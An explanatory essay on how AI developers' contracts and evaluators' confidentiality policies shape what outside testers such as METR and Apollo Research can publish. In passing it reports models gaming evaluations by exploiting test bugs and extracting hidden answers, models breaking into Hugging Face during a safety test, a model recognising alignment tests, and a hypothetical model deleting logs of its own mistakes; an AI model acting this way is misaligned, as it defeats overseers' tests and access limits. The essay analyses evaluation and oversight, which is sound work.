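# What AI developers and their outside evaluators may say to each other and to the public

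## Who evaluates AI companies from outside, and why do the rules on talking matter?

An external evaluator is an outside organisation, paid or unpaid, that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety practices. The largest developers have worked with such organisations since about 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4. Developers ask evaluators to look for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks, and for signs that a model might deceive the people who run it. Evaluators do much of this work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a party from revealing information it receives. Other terms determine which models and documents the evaluator sees, which employees it may talk to and what it may publish.

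These terms matter because the public has few other sources of information. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but outsiders have no access to a non-public model (a model or version the company has not released), the company's internal tests, or its staff. They learn about these mostly from the company or from an evaluator it let in.

### The evaluators and their work

Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. One of the most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It describes itself as a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund METR, and it accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses a large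 amount of free access to their models.

Other nonprofits have narrower specialities. SecureBio measures what models can do in biology, and Redwood Research works on the danger of humans losing control of AI. Transluce studies how models behave, and its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists assessments from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, most of them for OpenAI and a few for Anthropic and Meta. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models before release. Commercial evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, with its AI business Faculty, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models.

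Most public attention goes to tests before release, in which an evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and studies what it does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length measured in the hours a human would need. The model cheated so often, by exploiting bugs in the tests or extracting hidden answers, that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither number. Government testers have found more concrete faults. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product that, under certain circumstances, would have let an attacker take remote control of the systems the agent was using.

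Evaluators also review a company's own account of its risks. METR's *Updates* lists reviews from October and November 2026 of two sections of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Such a reviewer checks the company's evidence and reasoning and may never run the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a practical reason for such reviews: few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to repeat the largest experiments.

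Outside evaluators sometimes investigate accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety test. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated, and their organisations released an analysis in the same week as OpenAI's technical report, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

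Finally, evaluators may work inside the company. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026, and staff from METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. Both companies have since taken on embedded evaluators, whose staff have access to some internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* covers Anthropic's arrangement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* covers OpenAI's.

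### What an evaluator needs from the company

Evaluators use their own methods, but the company supplies nearly all the material they examine. For the GPT-5.6 Sol test, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, a setup guide, written answers to a questionnaire about risk, and access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts). When the measurement failed, METR used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the general trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

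A model's chain of thought can change what a test result means. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research let GPT-5.5 believe that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. An evaluator who could not read the reasoning would have seen only the correct answers and might have been reassured. Results also depend on the test's set-up. The same document cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which a tenfold larger computing budget raised performance by up to 59%. An evaluator with too small a budget or the wrong tools will underestimate what the model can do.

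Most evaluators get much less access than METR did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey of the field in December 2025, found that most had only the access of an ordinary user. Evaluators also have little time. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model, but that SecureBio received four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that deeper access would make evaluations more rigorous and independent, but acknowledges that it would create a small risk of leaks and some extra work for company staff.

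### How a fact gets from the company to the public

A hypothetical example shows where the restrictions apply. A developer gives an unreleased model a long programming job and tells it not to change the activity log. In 4 of 50 runs, the model deletes entries that record its own mistakes. The safety team marks the test as failed and saves the result in a spreadsheet.

The company now knows the fact. Before the public can read it, an evaluator must learn it, be free to publish it, and put it where readers will find it.

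Limits on access restrict what an evaluator can learn from the company. The company may provide the model but withhold the spreadsheet. It may keep an approved-contact list, which names the employees an evaluator may talk to about substantive matters, and leave off the engineer who ran the test. Or the engineer may take part but give coached answers, prepared by managers or lawyers, that reflect the company's position more than the engineer's knowledge. The evaluator could still find the behaviour by running a similar test, but if the model deletes entries in 8% of runs, an evaluator with time for only ten runs has a 43% chance of missing it. The company can also reduce access once a review has begun. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides fix access rights in advance, partly so that a developer cannot stop an evaluator from following up a worrying finding.

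Even if the evaluator sees the spreadsheet, its contract determines whether it may publish what it knows. The NDA may cover the result. The company may hold publication approval, a contractual right to review a report and refuse its release, or a narrower right of redaction, which lets it have specific information removed. The evaluator may also be barred from publishing what the engineer mentions in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo Research's current terms at OpenAI, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to the fact or Apollo can establish it independently. A company may even have a right of silent exit, which lets it withdraw from an evaluation without the public learning that it took part. METR offered that right to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot study behind its *Frontier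 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

A fact that the evaluator is free to publish can still fail to reach readers. The evaluator may leave it out to avoid conflict with the company. METR acknowledges that it dropped some unflattering claims about companies that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. An evaluator may also follow a no-comment policy, a rule to neither confirm nor deny certain facts, so that a journalist who asks about deleted logs gets the same reply whether or not any were deleted. Or the result may reach the public only through the company's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, which may give an outside test only a sentence. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, some cards do not even name the evaluators.

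If a report does not mention deleted logs, its readers cannot tell whether the model never deleted any, the evaluator missed the deletion, or the company's lawyers removed the finding.

### Facts, relationships and wording

Discussions of evaluator secrecy often run together three restrictions that have different effects on the reader.

Secrecy about facts keeps particular information, such as the 4 runs in 50, from being published. Companies have ordinary reasons for it, since a test result can reveal how a model works or how someone might misuse it. If the report states that the company withheld something, readers know about the gap and can give its conclusions less weight.

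Secrecy about the relationship hides that the evaluator and the company are working together, or the terms on which they do so. Evaluators keep this kind of secret too. METR (2026) says its confidentiality policy covers its relationships with AI laboratories. Only the researchers directly involved in work on a non-public model may know which developer it concerns. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the contracts are usually confidential as well. This secrecy is a bigger problem for readers than a marked omission, because readers who do not know that an evaluation took place have no reason to ask what happened to it. A partial remedy is meta-transparency, an evaluator's right to disclose the conditions and limits under which it worked.

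A company that controls a report's wording can make a finding seem less serious without removing it. The company in the invented case might let the evaluator publish the four runs but ask it to replace "deleted evidence" with "logging anomalies".

The same contract term can serve more than one of these purposes, which helps explain the confusion. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared. METR reported an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and said it did not change any conclusions or the tone at their request. By METR's account, OpenAI used its approval right only to protect confidential information, but the right also legally allowed it to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information.

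### Why companies can set the terms

No US law now in force requires a developer to give external evaluators access. Outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or commissions one, and in both cases the company controls the terms, write Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They also report that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and that California has created an official designation for verification organisations but does not require developers to use one. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external assessors under specified conditions. The paper also cites earlier research on audits that were treated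 as external even though the developer had picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto bad results.

A company that dislikes an evaluator's work can therefore choose not to invite it back. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing windows and limited access to the same cause. METR says its need for good relations with companies influenced the decision to offer silent exit and made it slower to contest redactions. Both accounts describe evaluators being cautious in advance, without a company needing to threaten them.

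The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence when it investigates an air crash. Common Dreams quotes two writers, Arnold and Llerena, who contrast the board's work with the Hugging Face incident. As far as they knew, everyone who examined the OpenAI breach did so with OpenAI's consent.

Evaluators have some bargaining power, because a company that wants outside endorsement needs an outsider with a reputation to lose. They can also decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but that leaves the public without a finding.

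After METR's first work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, some people took it for an official auditor. METR replied that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under NDA, in which it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies had not formally committed to considering its results when deciding on release. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. For example, it could not give GPT-4 further training and never saw the final version. METR said its priority was to develop the science of evaluation for whoever might later do the auditing.

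METR's position has since improved in some respects. The companies in the 2026 pilot study had no right to approve METR's public report, although they could still withhold their own non-public information. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and a month later it attached a similar warning to the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

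## What do the contracts forbid, and for what reasons?

In November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. The wording of such contracts is rarely public. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative and took them from more than one agreement. Two call the evaluator "Supplier", while the third calls it "Receiving Party" and mentions a "Researcher". Readers cannot tell which evaluator signed which clause, or what else each contract contains.

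One excerpt, the general confidentiality clause, defines what the evaluator must keep secret. Another, the publication clause, sets the conditions for publishing research. The last, which I call the expiry clause, lists the cases in which the duty of secrecy ends.

A variant of the earlier invented example shows what the contracts do in practice. Ten days before the planned release of a model, an external evaluator finds that the model deleted log entries about its own mistakes in 4 of 50 test runs. The evaluator tells the developer, which decides to release it on schedule. The evaluator thinks this is dangerous and wants to warn people.

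### What counts as confidential

The general confidentiality clause covers any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator gets during the work. In the example, that includes the release date, the company's own test scores, and an engineer's explanation of why the model deletes entries. The evaluator may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI. Read literally, the clause stops the evaluator from using the engineer's explanation to design a better test for another developer's model, even if it never reveals where the idea came from.

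The clause also covers the evaluator's "work product". The excerpts don't define this, but in service contracts it usually means whatever the supplier produces on the job. Here that would be the 50 transcripts, the count of four and the evaluator's written analysis. The evaluator must therefore treat its own findings as OpenAI's confidential information. The publication clause also provides for contracts in which OpenAI owns the work product and licenses it back to the evaluator. An evaluator that brings its own test can keep it out of the definition, but must show that it already had the material.

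The terms of the agreement are confidential too. If a journalist asks why the evaluator has published nothing about the new model, the evaluator cannot reply that its contract requires OpenAI's approval. OpenAI weakened this restriction by publishing the excerpts, because information stops being confidential if it becomes public through no fault of the evaluator. The evaluator still could not tell the journalist which terms it had signed. Some later agreements are more open. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for Transluce's staff there.

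The publication clause also covers non-public models and everything they output. It treats each version and snapshot (a saved copy of a model at one point in its development) as a separate model, and judges whether a model is public as of the day the evaluator proposes to publish. The date rule helps evaluators because a model that was secret during the test may be public by the time the report is ready, but the snapshot rule often cancels that benefit. OpenAI gives testers early versions of its models, and sometimes "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, including harmful ones. If the released version differs from the tested one, the tested version is still non-public.

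### Approval, expiry and exceptions

The publication clause lets an evaluator publish its work for research or education if the use is not commercial, the work reveals no confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI has approved the publication in writing. The approval requirement covers the whole text, including any part that contains nothing confidential. In its accompanying explanation, OpenAI says its reviews are for protecting confidential information and checking facts, but the clause does not limit them to those purposes. The clause also sets no deadline for an answer, so the developer in the example could keep the warning from appearing before release by taking more than ten days to reply.

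OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that came out after its review. These reports show that OpenAI sometimes approves publication, but not how often it refuses, because an evaluator under these terms could not announce a refusal.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has held approval rights over outside work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic accepted narrower rights in spring 2026, when it let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford study how people use its Claude models. It could review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The agreements explicitly allowed the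 researchers to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. They show that a company can protect its secrets without a general right to approve the report, though these studies concerned products already on sale, where generous terms are easier to grant than in a test of an unreleased model.

Under the expiry clause, the duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. Under such a clause, Apollo Research could not have published an ordinary fact it learned while assessing GPT-4o in August 2024 until after it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, when the fact would have been mainly of historical interest.

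The expiry clause has a more useful exception, which lets an evaluator publish without approval the results of non-commercial research on a version that OpenAI has made generally available. The evaluator can also publish anything that was already public, that a third party rightfully gave it, or that its staff developed independently, if those staff had no access to OpenAI's confidential information.

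Finally, the evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception protects an evaluator that receives a subpoena, but not one that wants to warn a regulator on its own initiative. US trade-secret law separately protects individuals who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to a government official, even if the report contains a trade secret. That protection may not cover a report that a model deletes its own logs, because the deletion may not violate any law.

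Similar language was still in use in October 2026, when Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Reuters did not say which company had written it, and noted that technology firms typically impose such terms on the businesses they work with. Requiring consent for confidential information gives a company less power than approving the whole report, but the difference shrinks if the contract defines the evaluator's own results as confidential.

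### The same result before and after release

The table shows how the publication and expiry clauses apply to the invented finding of 4 deletions in 50 runs, assuming that the evaluator wants to publish the finding as non-commercial research and that it is not a trade secret.

| Status of the version that the evaluator tested | Publication clause | Expiry clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Confidential. The evaluator needs written permission. | Confidential for two years unless OpenAI approves publication. |
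| Released | No longer a non-public model, but OpenAI must still approve the text. | The evaluator may publish without approval. |
| Unreleased, but OpenAI has released a later version | Confidential, as before the launch. | Confidential for two years unless OpenAI approves publication. |

Ten days before release, the evaluator can argue with the developer and ask for permission to publish, but it cannot warn customers, the press or another evaluator. Once the developer releases the tested version, what the evaluator can say depends on which clause it signed.

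Secrecy about a released model protects the company very little, because anyone can repeat the test. If the model deletes entries in 8% of runs, a user who runs it 50 times has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one deletion. That user can publish the result at once, but the evaluator that found the problem first may have less freedom. It could repeat the test on the public version, but it might still need approval under the publication clause, and OpenAI could object under the general confidentiality clause that the evaluator was using confidential knowledge of where to look.

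The last row of the table is more worrying because customers are using a similar, later version of a model that deletes evidence, and the evaluator cannot tell them. The developer may have fixed the fault in the later version, so the old result would not prove that it remains, but it would give outsiders a good reason to check. If a developer uses a model internally and never releases it, the date rule never helps the evaluator, even though internal use can itself be risky. METR's pilot study of early 2026 was about that risk.

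### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with direct payment, credits that cover the cost of running its models, or both. Some evaluators decline on principle. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct conflict of interest. But an evaluator that relies on fees still has a reason to want the next contract, and the company decides who gets it.

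METR takes no money from companies and also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI developers. According to its own funding update, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse this money. Foundations and individuals provide much of its support, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. Few other evaluators are likely to find donors on that scale, so a general ban on fees might reduce the number of evaluators without making them more independent.

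Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. Shares would be a worse incentive than fees, because a shareholder loses money when a damaging finding lowers the company's value.

### What secrecy protects

The best general argument for these contracts is that they let evaluators see information they otherwise would not. OpenAI says it uses non-disclosure agreements to make this possible. It has given some testers access to its models' chains of thought, versions of the models with fewer safeguards, and selected internal results. A company would probably share much less if it expected all of it to be published.

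Compulsory openness could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that must publish every alarming test result can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests. METR acknowledged this danger when it proposed in June 2025 that developers share more about risks, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Even someone who cares only about safety should therefore accept some confidentiality, though how much and for how long depends on what the company is protecting.

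Trade secrets seem to be the companies' main concern. A developer may spend months finding a better way to train a model, and a rival that reads the method in an evaluator's report can copy it without doing that work. Anthropic says information about computing resources and training can be commercially sensitive. US courts protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that let evaluators publish its methods could lose the right to stop others from using them.

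This is a good reason to conceal how a company built a model, but a much weaker reason to conceal how the model behaves. A rival cannot build anything from knowing that a competitor's model deletes logs in 8% of runs. Test results have some commercial value before a launch, because they show how good the next product is and suggest when it will arrive, but most of that value disappears on release. Training methods can stay valuable for longer, but OpenAI's contract protects ordinary confidential information for only two years.

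Companies also worry about evaluators that work for their competitors. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and could easily be testing unreleased models from two of them at once. To address this, METR limits how information spreads among its own staff. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and uses it even in conversations where everyone knows which model it means. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

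These precautions also limit the damage if someone breaks in. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers systematically probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but each evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is another organisation they could be stolen from.

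The developers have considered stronger measures for evaluators who work on their premises. One person told Reuters that these included having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Some separation is reasonable, because evaluators who move between developers cannot forget the training methods they have seen. But only a few dozen organisations do this work, and exclusive contracts would make it hard for any of them to compare companies, as METR did in its pilot. The fear that evaluators will privately pass secrets to rivals justifies rules about staff and data, but it gives little reason to hold back a public report that contains no trade secrets.

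Some test results are too dangerous to publish, such as a transcript in which an evaluator gets a model to explain a difficult step in making a biological weapon or to find a working attack on widely used software. The established practice for software flaws is to tell the maker privately and publish later, ideally after a fix. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it prefers to report them through private channels, avoids public bug trackers by default and restricts access to the messages inside OpenAI. The same approach suits a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, because the trick needs to stay secret until the developer has blocked it. Instructions for making a biological weapon may need to stay secret indefinitely, because no one can patch human biology.

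In both cases an evaluator can usually reveal that the danger exists without explaining how to exploit it. Anthropic's study of Claude usage suggests how little information may need to be withheld from outsiders. Where the data showed people breaking its rules, Anthropic shared most of the categories with the researchers, but withheld or altered those that described how people had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why. Tests that deliberately look for weapons knowledge would produce a higher proportion of dangerous material, but the evaluator could still publish the score without that material.

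Customer data needs the longest protection, because disclosing a private conversation about someone's health or legal trouble can still harm them after two years. In the Claude study, researchers worked with roughly 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. This protected users, but if a badly worded question put conversations in the wrong category, nobody could read the originals to catch the mistake. An evaluator investigating an accident might need to read the originals, since the conversation that set off the accident could be the main evidence. Privacy justifies keeping names and private text out of the report, but not hiding how often a model harmed its users.

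Legal privilege can prevent even the evaluator from seeing a document. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and a company that shows them to an outsider may lose that protection. Someone suing the company could then demand to read them. A company is therefore right to keep its lawyers' advice about an accident from an evaluator, however long ago the accident was. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that the model deleted its logs, the conversation may be privileged, but the fact that the model deleted them is not. This distinction is harder to enforce when lawyers run the internal investigation, because the clearest account of what happened may then be in documents that the evaluator cannot see.

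It matters whether a company withholds such material from the evaluator or only from the public, because an evaluator can judge whether a removal misleads the reader only if it has read the removed passage. When METR received employee-level access at Anthropic in October 2026, Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, instead listed customer data, privileged information and some architectural details as grounds for redaction.

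Stock-market rules will probably matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public. By the time of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic had filed its S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before listing its shares. An evaluator may learn before investors do that a flagship model has a serious fault. Trading on such information can be illegal, and so can passing it to someone who trades. METR already warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge.

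These rules justify silence until everyone can learn the news at once, which may take days or weeks, but they are a poor argument for permanent silence. A company that sells shares must tell investors about important risks, so the law may oblige it to disclose a serious finding. Closely controlling an evaluator's report could also create legal trouble for the company, because regulators may hold it partly responsible for an outside statement that it helped to prepare or endorsed.

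### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

Evaluators can resolve most of these conflicts by removing the sensitive detail and keeping the finding. This doesn't work when the detail is the finding or the main evidence for it. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

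In reinforcement learning, for example, a grader scores the model's attempts and the model learns to produce what scores well. Apollo Research says it found, in joint work with OpenAI, that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training goes on. How much reinforcement learning a model has had, and what the grader rewarded, is therefore evidence about whether the model will do what users ask, but it is also the kind of information a rival would most like to have.

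A similar problem affects the tests that companies use to show that their models are safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company's training has taught a model to game these tests. An evaluator would need to know what the training contained. If it found that the developer had trained the model on thousands of tasks closely resembling the safety test, a good score would mean little, but the evaluator could not explain why without describing the training.

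One solution is for the evaluator to publish its conclusion and keep the evidence private. Anthropic says it wants evaluators with deep access to share evidence and reasoned conclusions, because it cannot publish all the relevant information itself. Publishing only the conclusion works reasonably well if readers trust the evaluator and the field agrees on how to reach such conclusions. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field agrees. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same private evidence, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

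Often the evaluator can describe the evidence less precisely. It could write that the training included tasks similar to the test, without revealing the tasks or how the developer made them. Readers would then learn why the score is unreliable without rivals learning much. I think this would resolve many disputes, because the facts that matter for safety are usually less detailed than those that matter commercially. But if the secret is that the developer uses a certain method at all, or how much computing power it used, there may be no vaguer description that is still useful.

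The remaining option is to show the full evidence to a smaller audience. In June 2025, METR proposed sharing some information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public. These readers could check an evaluator's reasoning without giving the method to every competitor. They would have to be competent and able to keep secrets, and the public would still have to trust them. But a conclusion that several independent groups have checked is more credible than one evaluator's alone.

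Someone must also decide whether a disputed detail is a trade secret. thezvi quotes terms from Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement that let OpenAI redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce when the details are of a bad training decision. Such details are both confidential and embarrassing, so a company can truthfully cite confidentiality even if its main motive is to avoid embarrassment. METR's agreement with Anthropic provides a partial check, since METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

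The 2025 excerpts contain no such check, and the expiry clause would not solve the problem. The evaluator could publish an ordinary test result after two years, but the training detail that explains it would stay secret for as long as it remained a trade secret.

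## Why do evaluators themselves refuse to comment?

Evaluators' contracts forbid them to share what a company has told them. Some evaluators also have a stricter policy of their own, refusing certain questions even when they have no confidential information to protect. A journalist who asks METR whether it is testing a particular company's next model should expect no answer, even if METR has never seen the model.

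### METR's rules

In February 2026, METR described how it keeps information confidential. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only the people on a project may see. The levels cover its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding, as well as the models it tests. Staff label documents and chat channels with their level so that nobody has to remember it. More of the staff can see METR's own methods, tasks and software, and METR eventually publishes much of this work.

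The tightest restrictions apply to information about non-public models, including what they can do and when METR will test them. METR gives models animal codenames, and by default staff use these for the developers too, as in the "playful-panda lab". Anyone who overhears them learns that METR is testing something, but not whose model it is. METR also keeps sensitive policy projects closed to staff who don't work on them.

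Many of the other rules concern conversation. METR gives its staff standard responses to sensitive questions, and each new employee practises them in one-to-one mock questioning. The training teaches staff which facts to withhold, not how to make them sound better. METR also lists easy mistakes, such as naming a company in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room, or discussing secrets in a room with poor soundproofing. Staff report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, and METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them afterwards.

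METR's staff may comment on AI companies only from public information, and must make clear that they are doing so. They may say that one company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one model better than another at autonomous tasks. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model that comes close to doing a certain task. Most people who said this would be guessing, but if someone who works with unreleased models said it, listeners would take it as a report on what the companies have in private.

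### Why a truthful denial gives something away

METR's list of easy mistakes includes confirming that it does not have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". Suppose a journalist has learned that METR is testing an unreleased model from one of four companies, and thinks each equally likely. If METR truthfully denies that the model is from one of them, the chance for each of the other three rises from 25% to 33%. A second denial raises it to 50%, and a third identifies the developer.

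A habit of denying also changes what observers can infer from a refusal. Suppose an observer thinks it 30% likely that an evaluator has a certain model. If the evaluator denies access when it has none and declines to comment only when it has the model, "no comment" raises the observer's estimate to 100%. If the evaluator declines to comment whether or not it has the model, the estimate stays at 30%.

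Real organisations are likely to fall in between, because employees don't always follow policy. If *d* is the share of no-access cases in which the evaluator denies having access, the observer's estimate after a refusal is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − *d*)). The table assumes the observer knows the evaluator's habits.

| How often the evaluator denies access when it has none | Observer's estimate after "no comment" |
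|---|---|
| Always | 100% |
| 9 times in 10 | 81% |
| Half the time | 46% |
| 1 time in 10 | 32% |
| Never | 30% |

An occasional slip reveals the answer in that case but does little to weaken later refusals. If an evaluator usually answers honestly when it has no access, however, refusing the rest of the time gives it little protection. METR therefore has to train its whole staff, not only the people who know secrets.

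Governments have used the same reasoning for decades. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), an explainer from the US office that mediates disputes over public records, traces the official practice to 1975, when a journalist asked the CIA for information about the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine under cover of a mining venture. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had such information. This kind of reply is now often called a Glomar response. Unlike an ordinary refusal to release a record's contents, it conceals whether the record exists.

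The press had already reported the submarine story by then, but a leak does not count as official acknowledgement. An evaluator may likewise have to decline to discuss access that newspapers have reported, because commenting could confirm what was only a rumour.

British law also lets public bodies refuse to confirm or deny that they hold information. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, quotes a tribunal on why they may do this even when they hold nothing. If they could refuse only when they held the information, a refusal would reveal that they had it. The ICO also describes a request for a list of advanced weapons that Britain might or might not have. The tribunal accepted that a hostile power would be interested to learn that Britain had no such weapons, because it would then know that it needed no countermeasures. Similarly,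 a rival that learns that no evaluator has a company's next model might conclude that the launch is not close.

An evaluator with a policy of uniform refusal can still answer some questions. *Consistent Glomarization*, an entry on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, gives the example of a witness who refuses to say whether an affair took place in New York or Chicago but answers "no" about Miami, which makes the refusals revealing. It proposes refusing whenever the questioner would think it likely enough that the speaker wants to hide the honest answer. Under this rule, an evaluator could deny that it is testing a secret model from a supermarket chain, because nobody would expect a supermarket chain to have one.

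Public bodies have to justify this kind of refusal. US courts routinely accept a refusal on national security grounds if the agency gives a logical or plausible account of the harm, and the requester can appeal. Agencies also "split" requests, answering the parts they safely can and refusing only the rest. The British regulator has overruled the Financial Conduct Authority's use of one ground for refusing. No equivalent body reviews an evaluator's refusals, so the evaluator and the companies it works with decide how much it refuses to discuss.

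### What the public loses

An evaluator that neither confirms nor denies having access to a model cannot correct false beliefs about that access. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that many people in AI safety believed METR had continuing access to models before release. By his account, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. METR could have settled the matter by denying that it had access, but its policy now treats such a denial as a slip.

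METR found a partial way around this problem. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an interview published two months later, METR's founder said that nobody should rely on METR to warn them if a company was doing something bad. Barnes also said that companies had provided help ranging from free credits to early models, but that it might not be possible to discuss all of it. This gave listeners the more important fact, that they could not count on a warning from METR, without revealing which models METR had.

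General warnings are difficult too. Suppose an evaluator has unreleased models from two companies, and both models hide their mistakes from the people supervising them. The evaluator wants to warn the public to expect this in the next generation of products. But the warning would reveal that at least one company has such a model, and only a few companies could have built it. A METR employee in this position could cite only public evidence, which might not exist yet. METR can make more general statements in its official communications, but the contracts still apply to them.

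METR chooses some of this restraint. Barnes told AXRP that METR is not an advocacy group, and compared it to people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn instead of writing angry letters about it. This is a reasonable role for a technical organisation, as long as someone can publish the measurements.

An evaluator that never comments withholds good news as well as bad. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that an evaluator has seen something alarming in an unreleased model. If the evaluator announced every month that it had seen nothing alarming, and stopped only when this was no longer true, the first month without an announcement would raise their estimate to 100%. The company might regard this as a leak, but it would usefully warn the public. If the evaluator never commented, the estimate should stay at 10%, whatever the evaluator had seen.

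Some people will treat an evaluator's silence as reassurance. Someone who wrongly believes that the evaluator would speak up in nine out of ten alarming cases will lower their estimate of the chance that this case is alarming from 10% to about 1%. People may be more likely to make this mistake when the evaluator is a respected safety organisation, because they expect it to raise the alarm.

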